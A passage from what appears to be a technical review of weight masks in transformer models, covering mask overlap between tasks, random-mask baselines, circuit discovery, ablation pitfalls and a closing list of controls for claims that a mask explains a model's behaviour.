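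An experiment could narrow this down by taking a single set of adapters with equal numbers of parameters on Q, K, V and O, and removing them from each projection alone, from Q and K together, and from V and O together, over the same layers. Scoring both correct answers and changes in probability would show whether the choice of score matters. Repeating the experiment for memorised facts and for general instructions would show whether the relative importance of Q and V depends on the task.

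Which weights to train is also unresolved. He and colleagues got better results from training attention than the MLP, while Kunz's results and the single-adapter results of Zhang, He and colleagues point towards the MLP. The evidence on O is limited because the SMT experiments did not include it as a candidate, and Shao and Wu did not compare it with an alternative of equal size. Comparing all seven projections would require the same model and budget throughout, with the learning rate tuned for each projection.

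## Whether masks differ between tasks, and which layers they select

A mask calibrated on photographs of cars might select nearly the same weights as one calibrated on handwritten digits. It would then describe the model in general and show little about how the model recognises cars. To check this, researchers calibrate masks for several tasks on the same model and measure their overlap.

### Intersection over union

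The usual measure divides the number of weights that two masks $A$ and $B$ share by the number that at least one of them selects:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Identical masks have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and masks with no weights in common have an IoU of 0. If two masks each select 100 weights and share 50, half of each mask is shared, but the IoU is only 50/150, or about 0.33. For masks of equal size with an IoU of $J$, the shared fraction of each mask is $2J/(1+J)$.

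Random masks overlap too. If each selects a share $p$ of the weights, a share $p^2$ falls in both and $2p - p^2$ in at least one, so the expected IoU is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

Two random 10% masks have an expected IoU of 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. For two random 50% masks it is about 0.33, so an IoU is hard to interpret without knowing the masks' sparsity.

### Overlap between low-sensitivity masks

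Iurada and colleagues compared masks calibrated on different tasks, each selecting the least sensitive 10% of the weights. The average intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.7 for ViT-B/32 and between 0.3 and 0.5 for T5-Small. On average, two tasks therefore shared about 82% or more of their selected weights in the image model and roughly 46% to 67% in the language model. The overlap was higher in larger models of both kinds.

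These figures are far above 0.05, but much of the overlap could come from the preference for Q and K, which hold about 17% of the block weights in ViT-B/32 and 21% in T5-Small. If two masks each selected a tenth of the model at random from Q and K, their IoU would be about 0.43 in ViT-B/32 and 0.30 in T5-Small. Chance overlap is higher still when the selected weights are spread unevenly across these matrices. In the first block of ViT-B/32, the mask for car models selects 98% of Q and 74% of K, and two random masks with those shares would have an IoU of 0.78 in that block. Shuffling each mask within each matrix would give a better baseline, because it would separate the overlap due to favoring the same matrices from the overlap due to selecting the same individual weights.

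Iurada and colleagues also tested whether weights that matter little for one task matter little for others. They used data from one task to find the least sensitive 10% of weights, set those weights to zero, and measured the pretrained model's accuracy on every task. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on all of them. Adding random noise to the same weights, scaled to how much those weights vary, gave similar results. They chose 10% because it was the most they could remove with little effect on the task used to select the weights, so only the results on the other tasks are informative. Removing a random 10% for comparison would show how much of this robustness depends on the sensitivity scores.

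The test succeeded for T5-Small even though its masks overlap less. This is possible if many more weights are insensitive than a mask selects. If 17.5% of the model's weights were equally insensitive on every task, and each mask selected 10% of the model's weights at random from that group, the masks would have an IoU of only 0.4, but all their weights would be safe to remove on every task.

High overlap between masks helps TaLoS, which calibrates its mask without data from the other tasks. It is also evidence against calling the mask task-specific, because if the masks for cars and digits are mostly the same, a mask alone gives little information about which task produced it.

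### Disjoint masks can still interfere

Different masks are not enough to show task-specific function either, since two random masks also differ. Wang and colleagues randomly divided an image model's weights into eight equal sets and fine-tuned the model separately on eight tasks, updating a different set for each. The masks had an IoU of zero, so adding the task vectors could not overwrite any task's changes.

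| Average accuracy over eight image tasks (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random disjoint sets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| Combined model | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| Combined model, relative to the separate models | 77.0 | 76.6 |

Combining the models did as much damage when they changed disjoint sets of weights as when they changed shared ones. Changes to different weights can still interfere, because every weight contributes to the same computation. TaLoS, whose masks overlap heavily, had a relative accuracy of 90.73% on the same eight tasks with ViT-B/32. How well task vectors combine therefore depends on more than whether they change the same weights.

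### What TALL-masks select

TALL-masks are restore masks that approximate one task's fine-tuned model from the sum of all the task vectors. On twenty image tasks with ViT-B/32, the separate fine-tuned models averaged 91.3% accuracy, while the model with the scaled sum averaged 60.6%. Applying each task's mask to the sum raised the average to 90.6%, or 99.2% of the separate models' accuracy. Masks based on weight size alone reached 75.3%. On three sets of language tasks with T5-Large, TALL-masks recovered between 95% and 102% of single-task accuracy, depending on the set and on how Wang and colleagues combined the task vectors.

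They then counted how many tasks selected each weight. Some weights appeared in only one task's mask, and they call these "selfish". Others appeared in none, and they call these "catastrophic" because they expect such weights to cause interference without helping any task. Deleting the changes in these weights improved the combined model:

| Accuracy of the combined ViT-B/32 model (%) | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
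|---|---|---|---|
| All changes added | 70.8 | 65.4 | 60.6 |
| Without weights that no mask selects | 73.8 | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| Also without weights that one mask selects | 75.0 | 70.4 | 65.4 |

Most of the gain comes from deleting the weights that no mask selects. Whether it helps to also delete the weights that only one task's mask selects depends on the merging method. With TIES-Merging, deleting these as well lowered accuracy on eight tasks from 75.9% to 74.8%.

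The counts are weaker evidence that tasks use separate weights. Eight independent random masks that each selected 30% of the weights would leave about 20% of the weights in exactly one mask and 6% in none. A weight can also be missing from every mask because the tasks agree about it. Suppose all eight tasks raise a weight by 0.1. For each task, the other seven contribute 0.7, and the rule selects the weight only if 0.1 is at least $\lambda_t \times 0.7$. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_t$ from 0.2 to 0.6, which put this threshold between 0.14 and 0.42, so no mask would select the weight even though every task changed it in the same way.

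### Grafted regions in a model trained on several tasks

Comparing masks between tasks is cleaner when they all come from one model that has learned every task. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on eight language datasets at once, then searched for a separate restore mask, or grafted region, for each. They measured overlap as the share of one task's region that lies inside another's. This share ranged from 7% to 43% and was highest for related tasks, such as two sentiment datasets.

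The overlap between regions is far above chance, although Panigrahi and colleagues describe the regions as almost disjoint. If the regions are about as small as their single-task ones, at 0.01% of the model, a random region would contain 0.01% of another. An overlap of even 7% would be about 700 times that. Some overlap above chance is likely for any pair of tasks, because a search for useful changes is more likely to select weights that moved during training.

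Panigrahi and colleagues also restored one region at a time and measured the accuracy gain on every task, as a share of the gain from full multi-task training. Each region recovered 82% to 97% of the gain on its own task and usually much less on unrelated tasks. However, a region for news topics recovered 68% of the gain on a paraphrase dataset, so transfer did not always follow the obvious similarities between tasks.

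Overlap between regions is a poor measure of shared function. In the sentiment tasks, one region contained only 31% of the other's weights but recovered 90% of the gain on the other's task, so mostly different sets of weights can support nearly the same skill. Transfer between two paraphrase datasets worked in only one direction. The first dataset's region recovered 56% of the gain on the second, but the second's region lowered accuracy on the first below the pretrained model's.

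Restoring the regions for a group of tasks together also kept around 70% of the gain on those tasks and related ones, and ten further steps of optimisation raised this to around 80%. Multi-task training with AdamW also produced regions with little overlap, without the penalty that single-task training with AdamW had needed. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that learning several tasks together makes a model more likely to store skills in separate places.

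This is better evidence of task-specific masks than the TaLoS overlaps are, because restoring a region mostly helps its own task and related ones. It applies to changes made in fine-tuning, whereas TaLoS scores the pretrained weights. The two results are compatible because tasks can share the same insensitive weights and still depend on different fine-tuning changes.

### Which layers the masks select

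Masks also differ in how they are distributed across layers. The TaLoS pattern of Q and K repeats in every block. The LoRI mask for Llama-3-8B is denser in the layers nearest the output, which suggests that these layers changed more during calibration on school mathematics.

Zuo and colleagues compared which whole layers were selected for different tasks in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. For each of four datasets, they ranked the layers by how much interfering with each layer's attention or MLP output changed the fine-tuned model's prediction, and selected the top seven. The IoU between the selected sets averaged 39.5% over the six pairs of datasets. It was highest for Chinese and English instructions, at 75.0%, and lowest for three other pairs, at 27.3% each.

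Two random sets of seven layers out of 24 share about two layers on average, which gives an expected IoU of about 18%. The observed overlap is about twice that, but the first three layers were in all four sets and account for most of it. An IoU of 27.3% corresponds to three shared layers, so those pairs agreed on nothing else. Outside the first three layers, each set contains four of the remaining 21, and random choices would share 0.76 of a layer on average. Apart from the two instruction datasets, the pairs did no better than this. (The figures are slightly inconsistent: the layers listed for programming and for the general instruction set Dolly have five in common, where the reported average implies four.)

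The first layers may rank highly regardless of the task, because interfering with an early layer alters the input to every later one and so can disrupt almost any prediction. Zuo and colleagues found that early layers also dominated in the other Qwen and Llama models they examined. Bair and colleagues found heads in the first two layers that were needed for nearly every task.

Being important to the prediction also does not make these layers essential to train. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Zuo and colleagues chose eight layers for LoRA, either from the whole model or only from its second half. The table gives the perplexity after training, where lower is better:

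| Layers adapted | Programming | English instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top eight of all 24 | 2.294 | 4.821 |
| Top eight of the last twelve | 2.308 | 4.907 |
| Last eight, without ranking | 2.343 | 5.031 |

Excluding the first twelve layers raised perplexity by only 0.6% and 1.8%, even though they included all three layers that had ranked highly for every dataset.

No single pattern by depth holds across methods:

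| What the researchers measured | Model | Where it was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of LoRA entries (LoRI) | Llama-3-8B | Top layers |
| Size of Q updates (Deng) | Qwen3-4B | Layers 21 to 35 of 36 |
| Gradient available to an adapter (Zhang, He and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | One early MLP down projection |
| Effect on the prediction (Zuo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | First three layers, then varying with the task |

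In these examples, weights moved furthest in late layers, while gradients and effects on the prediction peaked in early layers. This pattern is tentative because the examples also differ in model and task. It is consistent with the way a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later layers, which the size of the weight update does not measure.

### Differences between tasks and noise between samples

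Masks for different tasks may also differ because each is calibrated on a limited sample of data. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to calibrate several masks on separate samples from the same task. If those masks have an IoU of 0.7, an IoU of 0.7 between tasks is not evidence that the tasks differ. Iurada and colleagues report no such repeats, so some of the disagreement between their T5-Small masks could be sampling noise.

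Zuo and colleagues repeated the calibration with five separate samples of 30 inputs. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top-seven layer sets from these samples had an average IoU of 0.653, or about 5.5 shared layers. The sets for different tasks shared 3.8 on average. This suggests that the task affects which layers are selected, but the comparison is imperfect because the repeats scored layers by switching off parts of the pretrained model, while the task comparison used fine-tuned models.

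Their experiments on Qwen2.5-3B allow a closer comparison because both measurements use the pretrained model. Repeated samples of 30 inputs again gave an average IoU of 0.653, or about eight layers in common for sets of ten. Samples from different datasets gave 0.453 to 0.512, or between six and seven layers in common if those sets also had ten. Changing the task would then replace only one or two more layers than drawing a new sample from the same task. Increasing the sample size to 100 inputs raised the IoU between repeats only slightly, to 0.685.

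The choice of calibration task had a modest effect on training too. Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on English instructions reached 75.2% accuracy with layers chosen on the same kind of data and 73.5% with layers chosen on programming data. Random layers gave 70.2%, though the paper does not specify the training data for that figure. If it was also English instructions, layers chosen on programming data kept about two-thirds of the advantage over random selection.

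## From a mask to an explanation

A mask that selects 1% of a model's weights and still preserves a task, or is enough to learn it, looks like the start of an explanation. The argument is that these weights do the work, so someone who wants to know how the model does the task can study them and ignore the rest. This follows only if four more things are true:

1. Other selections of the same size would do worse.
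2. The intact model already used the selected weights in this way, so the mask found the function and did not create it.
3. Removing weights in a test takes away their contribution and nothing else.
4. A small selection is simple enough for a person to understand.

### Random masks and the choice of weights

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained OPT, an older family of open language models from Meta, with update masks that picked weights at random. They used 1,000 training examples from each of eleven language datasets and averaged the test scores:

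| Average score | All weights | LoRA | Random 0.1% | Random 0.01% | Random 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 62.36 | 62.04 | 62.06 | 60.59 | 57.03 |
| OPT-1.3b | 70.16 | 70.81 | 70.88 | 70.34 | 66.68 |
| OPT-13b | 75.82 | 75.86 | 75.83 | 76.06 | 75.15 |

The largest model learned these tasks almost as well with 0.001% of its weights, about 130,000, as with all of them. This required an unusually high learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For the sparsest masks, the best learning rate could be as high as 0.1, a rate that made the other methods diverge.

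Sparse masks need large steps because fewer weights have to produce the same change in output. Suppose that raising any weight by a small amount raises the output by the same amount, and the task requires a rise of 1. Each weight has to move by 0.0001 if 10,000 are trainable, but by 0.01 if only 100 are. Large steps are also safer when fewer weights can change. For a linear model, Xu and Zhang proved that the curvature of the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of trainable weights, so the largest stable learning rate grows as that share falls.

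Any comparison with a random baseline depends on the learning rate. Weights with large effects on the output can be trained with smaller steps, so a learning rate that suits a mask selecting those weights may be too low for a random mask of the same size. Xu and Zhang note that earlier studies usually treated random masks as a weak baseline.

The masks all selected weights from both Q and V, and none selected weights from K, O or the MLP. The results therefore show that individual entries of Q and V are largely interchangeable for learning such tasks, but they do not show that one matrix is as good as another.

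Within a matrix, masks made of whole columns scored lower than random ones, and their scores fell faster as the number of trainable weights shrank. *SliceFine* (2025), by contrast, reports similar accuracy for random entries and contiguous blocks of rows or columns, using random masks that change during training.

Larger training sets made the number of trainable weights matter more. With the full 27,300 examples of the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, OPT-1.3b scored 81.2 after full fine-tuning, 80.1 with a random 0.1% of the weights and 72.2 with 0.001%. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the corresponding scores stayed close even with 67,300 examples, at 95.1, 95.4 and 94.8. A random mask may do well partly because the task requires little new learning.

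Later work extends the finding beyond Q and V. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) trained the final classification layer and a random selection of weights from across the model, excluding only the table that turns tokens into vectors. They report that this is competitive with LoRA on text classification with Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b. They suggest that any restriction on how much the model can change may work well when training data is limited, whether or not it singles out special weights.

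Defenders of calibrated masks can reply that selection matters more on harder tasks. On instruction following, Panda and colleagues' calibrated masks clearly beat a random one. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* reviews work on mathematical reasoning in which random masks outperformed LoRA, and masks that used information from full fine-tuning did better still.

Selection also matters when removing parameters. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied four Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much more active each was on the model's own task than on reading questions and everyday dialogue. Deleting the lowest-ranked neurons did less harm than deleting random ones at every level from 5% to 35%. Deleting the highest-ranked 10% destroyed performance.

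Two random draws are a weak baseline, and a total collapse could mean that the model needs those neurons to write any text at all. Deleting even the lowest-ranked neurons interfered with writing. After deleting 30% of them, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs failed to stop properly or became repetitive. However, these results show that a model can depend on some neurons far more than on others, even if many different weights would work equally well for learning a new task.

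### Masks that create behaviour

A learned mask can make a model perform a task without showing how the model performed it before. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (2026) introduces Bit-Mask Tuning, which teaches a language model new tasks only by setting some of its weights to zero. The method learns a mask over the MLP gate projections and leaves all other weights unchanged. In the largest models tested, deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights matched full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning, supervised training on examples, and distillation, where a model learns from a teacher's predictions.

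This mask has a sparsity below 0.05%, because it leaves out almost nothing. Everything the model learned lies in which weights the mask deletes.

Deleting a weight can give a neuron a new function. Suppose a neuron's gate computes $2a - 3b$, where $a$ is 1 when the text contains a number and $b$ is 1 when that number belongs to a date. The gate opens for numbers outside dates and stays shut for dates. If the mask deletes the weight −3, the gate opens for every number, which it did not do in the original model.

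A search over masks also has a great deal of room. Choosing 500,000 weights out of a billion takes

$$\log_2 \binom{10^9}{5 \times 10^5} \approx 6.2 \text{ million bits},$$

as much information as 390,000 ordinary 16-bit weights. Gradient descent on a mask is therefore a form of training, even though no weight takes a new value other than zero.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, found something similar in models that answer questions about pictures. They applied a mask with values between zero and one to a small language model and the layer that feeds it image features. This raised the score on GQA, a set of questions about images, from 5.7 to 59.5, compared with 58.3 after full fine-tuning. A mask that set exactly 0.05% of the weights to zero reached 59.1. They describe masking as uncovering capabilities already present in the pretrained weights.

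That may be right in the sense that pretraining supplied most of the useful parts. Some of the gain may also come from learning the expected form of the answers. But a model that scores 5.7 is not yet using those parts to answer the questions, so the mask cannot show how it answers them.

Applying the same search to a network with random weights gives some idea of how much a mask can create. Cao and colleagues used this control for BERT. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, used it for two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, on recognising which of 15 vowels or 24 consonants a speaker had pronounced:

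| Accuracy (%) | Whole pretrained network | Masked pretrained network | Masked random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, vowels | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 |
| HuBERT, consonants | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, vowels | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, consonants | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 |

For Wav2Vec 2.0, masking a random network worked better than training a classifier on the whole pretrained one. Wei and colleagues point out that masks on pretrained networks do better still, often by about ten points and sometimes by 25, so the masks must use something learned in pretraining. This is a good reply, but it supports only a claim about the difference between the last two columns. Chance accuracy is about 7% on vowels and 4% on consonants, so most of the accuracy above chance is available without any pretraining.

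In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked more closely at what a mask search does to weight-sparse transformers, which are small language models trained with nearly all their weights held at zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) had introduced these models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The search keeps some nodes, such as single neurons or single numbers within a query, key or value, and removes the rest. A set of nodes and the connections between them is called a circuit.

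One task was to continue sentences such as "when Rita left," with "he" or "she", which a circuit of about ten nodes could do. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, a rule the model had no reason to have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule more than 95% of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed fewer nodes, but a small circuit with high accuracy is evidently not enough to show that the model was already doing the task.

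The circuit for the real task was also misleading about Q and K. In the intact model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The selected circuit contained no query or key nodes, so this head gave every token equal weight. The head still worked because the search had kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone who used the mask to explain the intact model would wrongly conclude that this head does not need Q and K for the task, when the model uses them to find the name.

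In another experiment, two different rules gave the right answers on every sentence Drori used for the search. Of 100 runs with different random starting points, 77 reached a low loss. Many of these gave the wrong answers on sentences where the rules disagreed, while the intact model assigned an average probability of 0.81 to the correct pronoun on those sentences.

A researcher commenting on Drori's post proposes a stricter search that keeps a varying subset of the unselected nodes switched on. A circuit would then have to work whichever other nodes are active, not just under one pattern of removals. Drori also notes that methods that do not optimise the circuit directly for the task may be less prone to these problems.

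### What a removal test removes

Suppose two attention heads each produce one number, 3 and 1, and the output projection mixes them:

$$(3,\; 1)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (2,\; 7).$$

Removing the first head means replacing the 3 with 0 before the multiplication, which gives (−1, 1). If we instead keep the 3 and set the first entry of the product to zero, we get (0, 7). That 7 still includes 6 from the first head, and the second head's contribution of −1 to the first entry is lost.

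Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing program and compared the faulty method with the correct one on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057 across the heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

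Scoring by accuracy can also hide effects. The model got 99.5% of the word sequences right and none of the simple additions used as a comparison task, so its accuracy on addition could not fall, whatever Huang removed. On the word sequences, removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Measuring the log-probability of the correct answer detects changes in both cases.

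With the correct method, Huang selected the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which corresponds to multiplying its probability by about 0.66. Removing a random head lowered it by 0.029, and removing a random head from the same layers lowered it by 0.051. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the selected heads.

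So the heads matter for continuing the sequence, but the evidence that they matter especially for this task is weak. Removing them hurt the word task by 0.139 more than it hurt addition. About 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference, and 27% did in a larger repeat. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues also found heads that nearly every task needs. Evidence of task specificity was much stronger in the smaller DistilGPT2.

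In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) test for both sufficiency and necessity in DiscoGP, a method that learns a mask over weights and edges. An edge carries one component's output into another's input. The complement test inverts the finished mask, so the model keeps everything except the selected weights and edges. If the model still does the task, the selection has missed something that can do it.

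DiscoGP also trains the mask to pass this test. With $K$ possible answers $y_k$, it adds the penalty

$$R_{\text{rest}} = \sum_{x} \frac{1}{K}\Big(\log\frac{1}{p_{1-c}(y_1 \mid x)} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{p_{1-c}(y_K \mid x)}\Big),$$

where $x$ runs over the examples and $p_{1-c}$ is the probability that the model with the reversed mask gives to an answer. The penalty is lowest when all answers are equally likely, which for two answers means 50% each.

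On the GPT-2 task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", DiscoGP selected 1.8% of the weights and 2% of the edges. This selection chose the right name every time, and the rest of the model did so 49.2% of the time. On the task of choosing the grammatical word from a pair, the selection scored 98% and the rest of the model 26%. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 26% means the rest of the model still carries information about the answer but tends to choose the wrong word.

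Passing the complement test is weaker evidence when the search was trained to pass it, because the search can select any weights whose removal breaks the task, including those that nearly every task needs. The result still needs a comparison with random removals and with other tasks.

The test also does not show that a selection is the only one that works. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) modified DiscoGP to penalise edges used by an earlier circuit. On the same task, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with an IoU of 4.1%. Both circuits chose the right name every time, and both complements scored about 46%. The overlap is small, but the 96 shared edges are about twice the 46 or so expected for random circuits of these sizes, which would have an IoU of about 1.9%. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

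Both circuits pass, even though the first circuit's complement contains 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges and fails. The 96 edges that the two circuits share may be essential, or the other edges in the complement may disrupt the second circuit. Chen and colleagues found a recurring path of three edges that chooses the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. Removing it from the circuits they had found cut the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. Yet when they split the task by the order of the names, they found working circuits for each half that contained none of the three edges.

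The three-edge path runs from the input through the first MLP to the value projection of one late head, and from there to the output. Since no edge feeds the head's query or key, the head must attend to every token equally, as in Drori's pronoun circuit. Removing any one of these edges from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing the edges one at a time would not have shown that they matter.

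Chen and colleagues argue that each such circuit is one of many ways the model can support the task, not that it is meaningless. They conclude that researchers should stop presenting a single circuit as the mechanism.

Researchers also disagree about what should replace a removed part. Yu and colleagues prefer zeros, because activations copied from a similar sentence keep most of the original information. On the name task, the copied activations had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. But two sentences that differ only in a name should produce similar activations, so this figure does not show that the remaining information helps the model choose the name.

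Zeros can also cause problems by giving later layers inputs unlike any the model met in training. Many transformers also rescale the vectors before each layer to a standard size. If only a tenth of the parts that favour the right answer remain, this rescaling can amplify them and make up for the missing ones. When Drori held the rescaling at the intact model's values, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Holding it fixed made the circuits in one model behave more like the intact model on new kinds of sentences, but in another model it made them behave less like it.

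### Small circuits and understandable ones

Gao and colleagues provide the best case for turning a mask into an explanation. They trained small weight-sparse transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned a mask over nodes and replaced the activation of each unselected node with its average.

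One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, each edge being a single weight, and works as follows:

1. The first MLP produces two signals from the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.
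3. The last token has a constant query, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second signal to the last token, which makes the matching mark more likely.

Here Q and K find the mark, and V and O pass on which kind it is. This account is much more informative than a count of the selected weights in each matrix, because it explains what each selected part does.

Such an explanation can also predict mistakes. A different circuit determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the whole model, not just the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

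On average, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same loss on code. Part of this difference is automatic, because a model with few nonzero weights has few edges between any given set of nodes. But the quotation circuit has few nodes too. Removing the circuits also severely damaged performance on their tasks.

The sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and even their circuits can be hard to follow. Gao and colleagues simplified their account of the bracket circuit to six channels. These channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts that their account omits have another 1,217. Drori's results also show that the mask search can give a misleading account of a weight-sparse model.

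People usually get a sparse model by pruning one after training, but this does not seem to make its computation simpler. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, by 70% and 90%. Zhang then measured modularity, which is how cleanly the weights split into groups with few connections between them. The intact model scored 0.27, the 70% pruned model 0.54, and the 90% pruned model 1.03.

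For each of 100 classes, Zhang then searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about that class. Zhang trimmed the circuits so that they all reproduced their own models equally well. They then contained 15.0% of the nodes in the intact model and 15.8% in models pruned to either level and then fine-tuned on labelled pictures. In a model with 74,160 nodes, 15% is about 11,000. The pruned models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the intact model's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

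Pruned models are usually fine-tuned further to recover their accuracy, and this fine-tuning also changes them. Zhang therefore fine-tuned an unpruned copy in the same way. The unpruned copy's circuits grew by 0.24 percentage points, and the 70% pruned model's circuits were another 0.58 points larger. Fine-tuning alone also changed most measures of single neurons at least as much as 70% pruning did.

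The class circuits are still informative about what each class depends on. Zhang pruned the model to 70% without further training, then restored some of the removed weights to their original values. Restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to the class log-probabilities, while restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or in random sets undid at most 42%. Pruning had reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. This is strong evidence that the search selected relevant weights, even though a circuit with 11,000 nodes is too large for a person to interpret.

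Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around a few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation the model has already learned. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same image model with sparse weights from the start. If Zhang is right, masks calibrated on ordinary models are closer to Zhang's case than to Gao's, because those models have already learned their computations.

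Weight-sparse models may also help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with layers that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether researchers can understand individual weights across all the training text instead of on one task. If they can, their explanations would depend less on a mask search.

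### Controls for a mask claim

A researcher who presents a mask as part of an explanation should do the following, as far as the claim requires:

- Compare the mask with random masks that select as many weights from each matrix, and tune the learning rate separately for each kind. A claim that one matrix matters more than another also needs equal-sized masks confined to each matrix.
- Repeat the calibration with new samples and random starting points, and report the overlap beside the overlap expected by chance.
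- Calibrate again after rescaling paired matrices in a way that leaves the model's function unchanged.
- Run any learned search on a network with random weights and on a nonsense version of the task.
- Check that the selected parts play the same role in the masked model as in the intact one, for instance that heads still attend to the same tokens.
- Test the masked model on inputs where different ways of doing the task would give different answers.
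- Remove the selection as well as keeping it, and compare the damage with that from matched random removals. Use examples that played no part in choosing the weights, and include unrelated tasks.
- Report log-probabilities alongside accuracy.
- State exactly where in the layer the removal happens and what replaces the removed part. Try a second replacement, and hold the normalisation at the intact model's scale.
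- If the masked or pruned model had further training, give an unmasked copy the same training.
- Say what the selected weights compute, and use that account to predict how the intact model will behave on new inputs.
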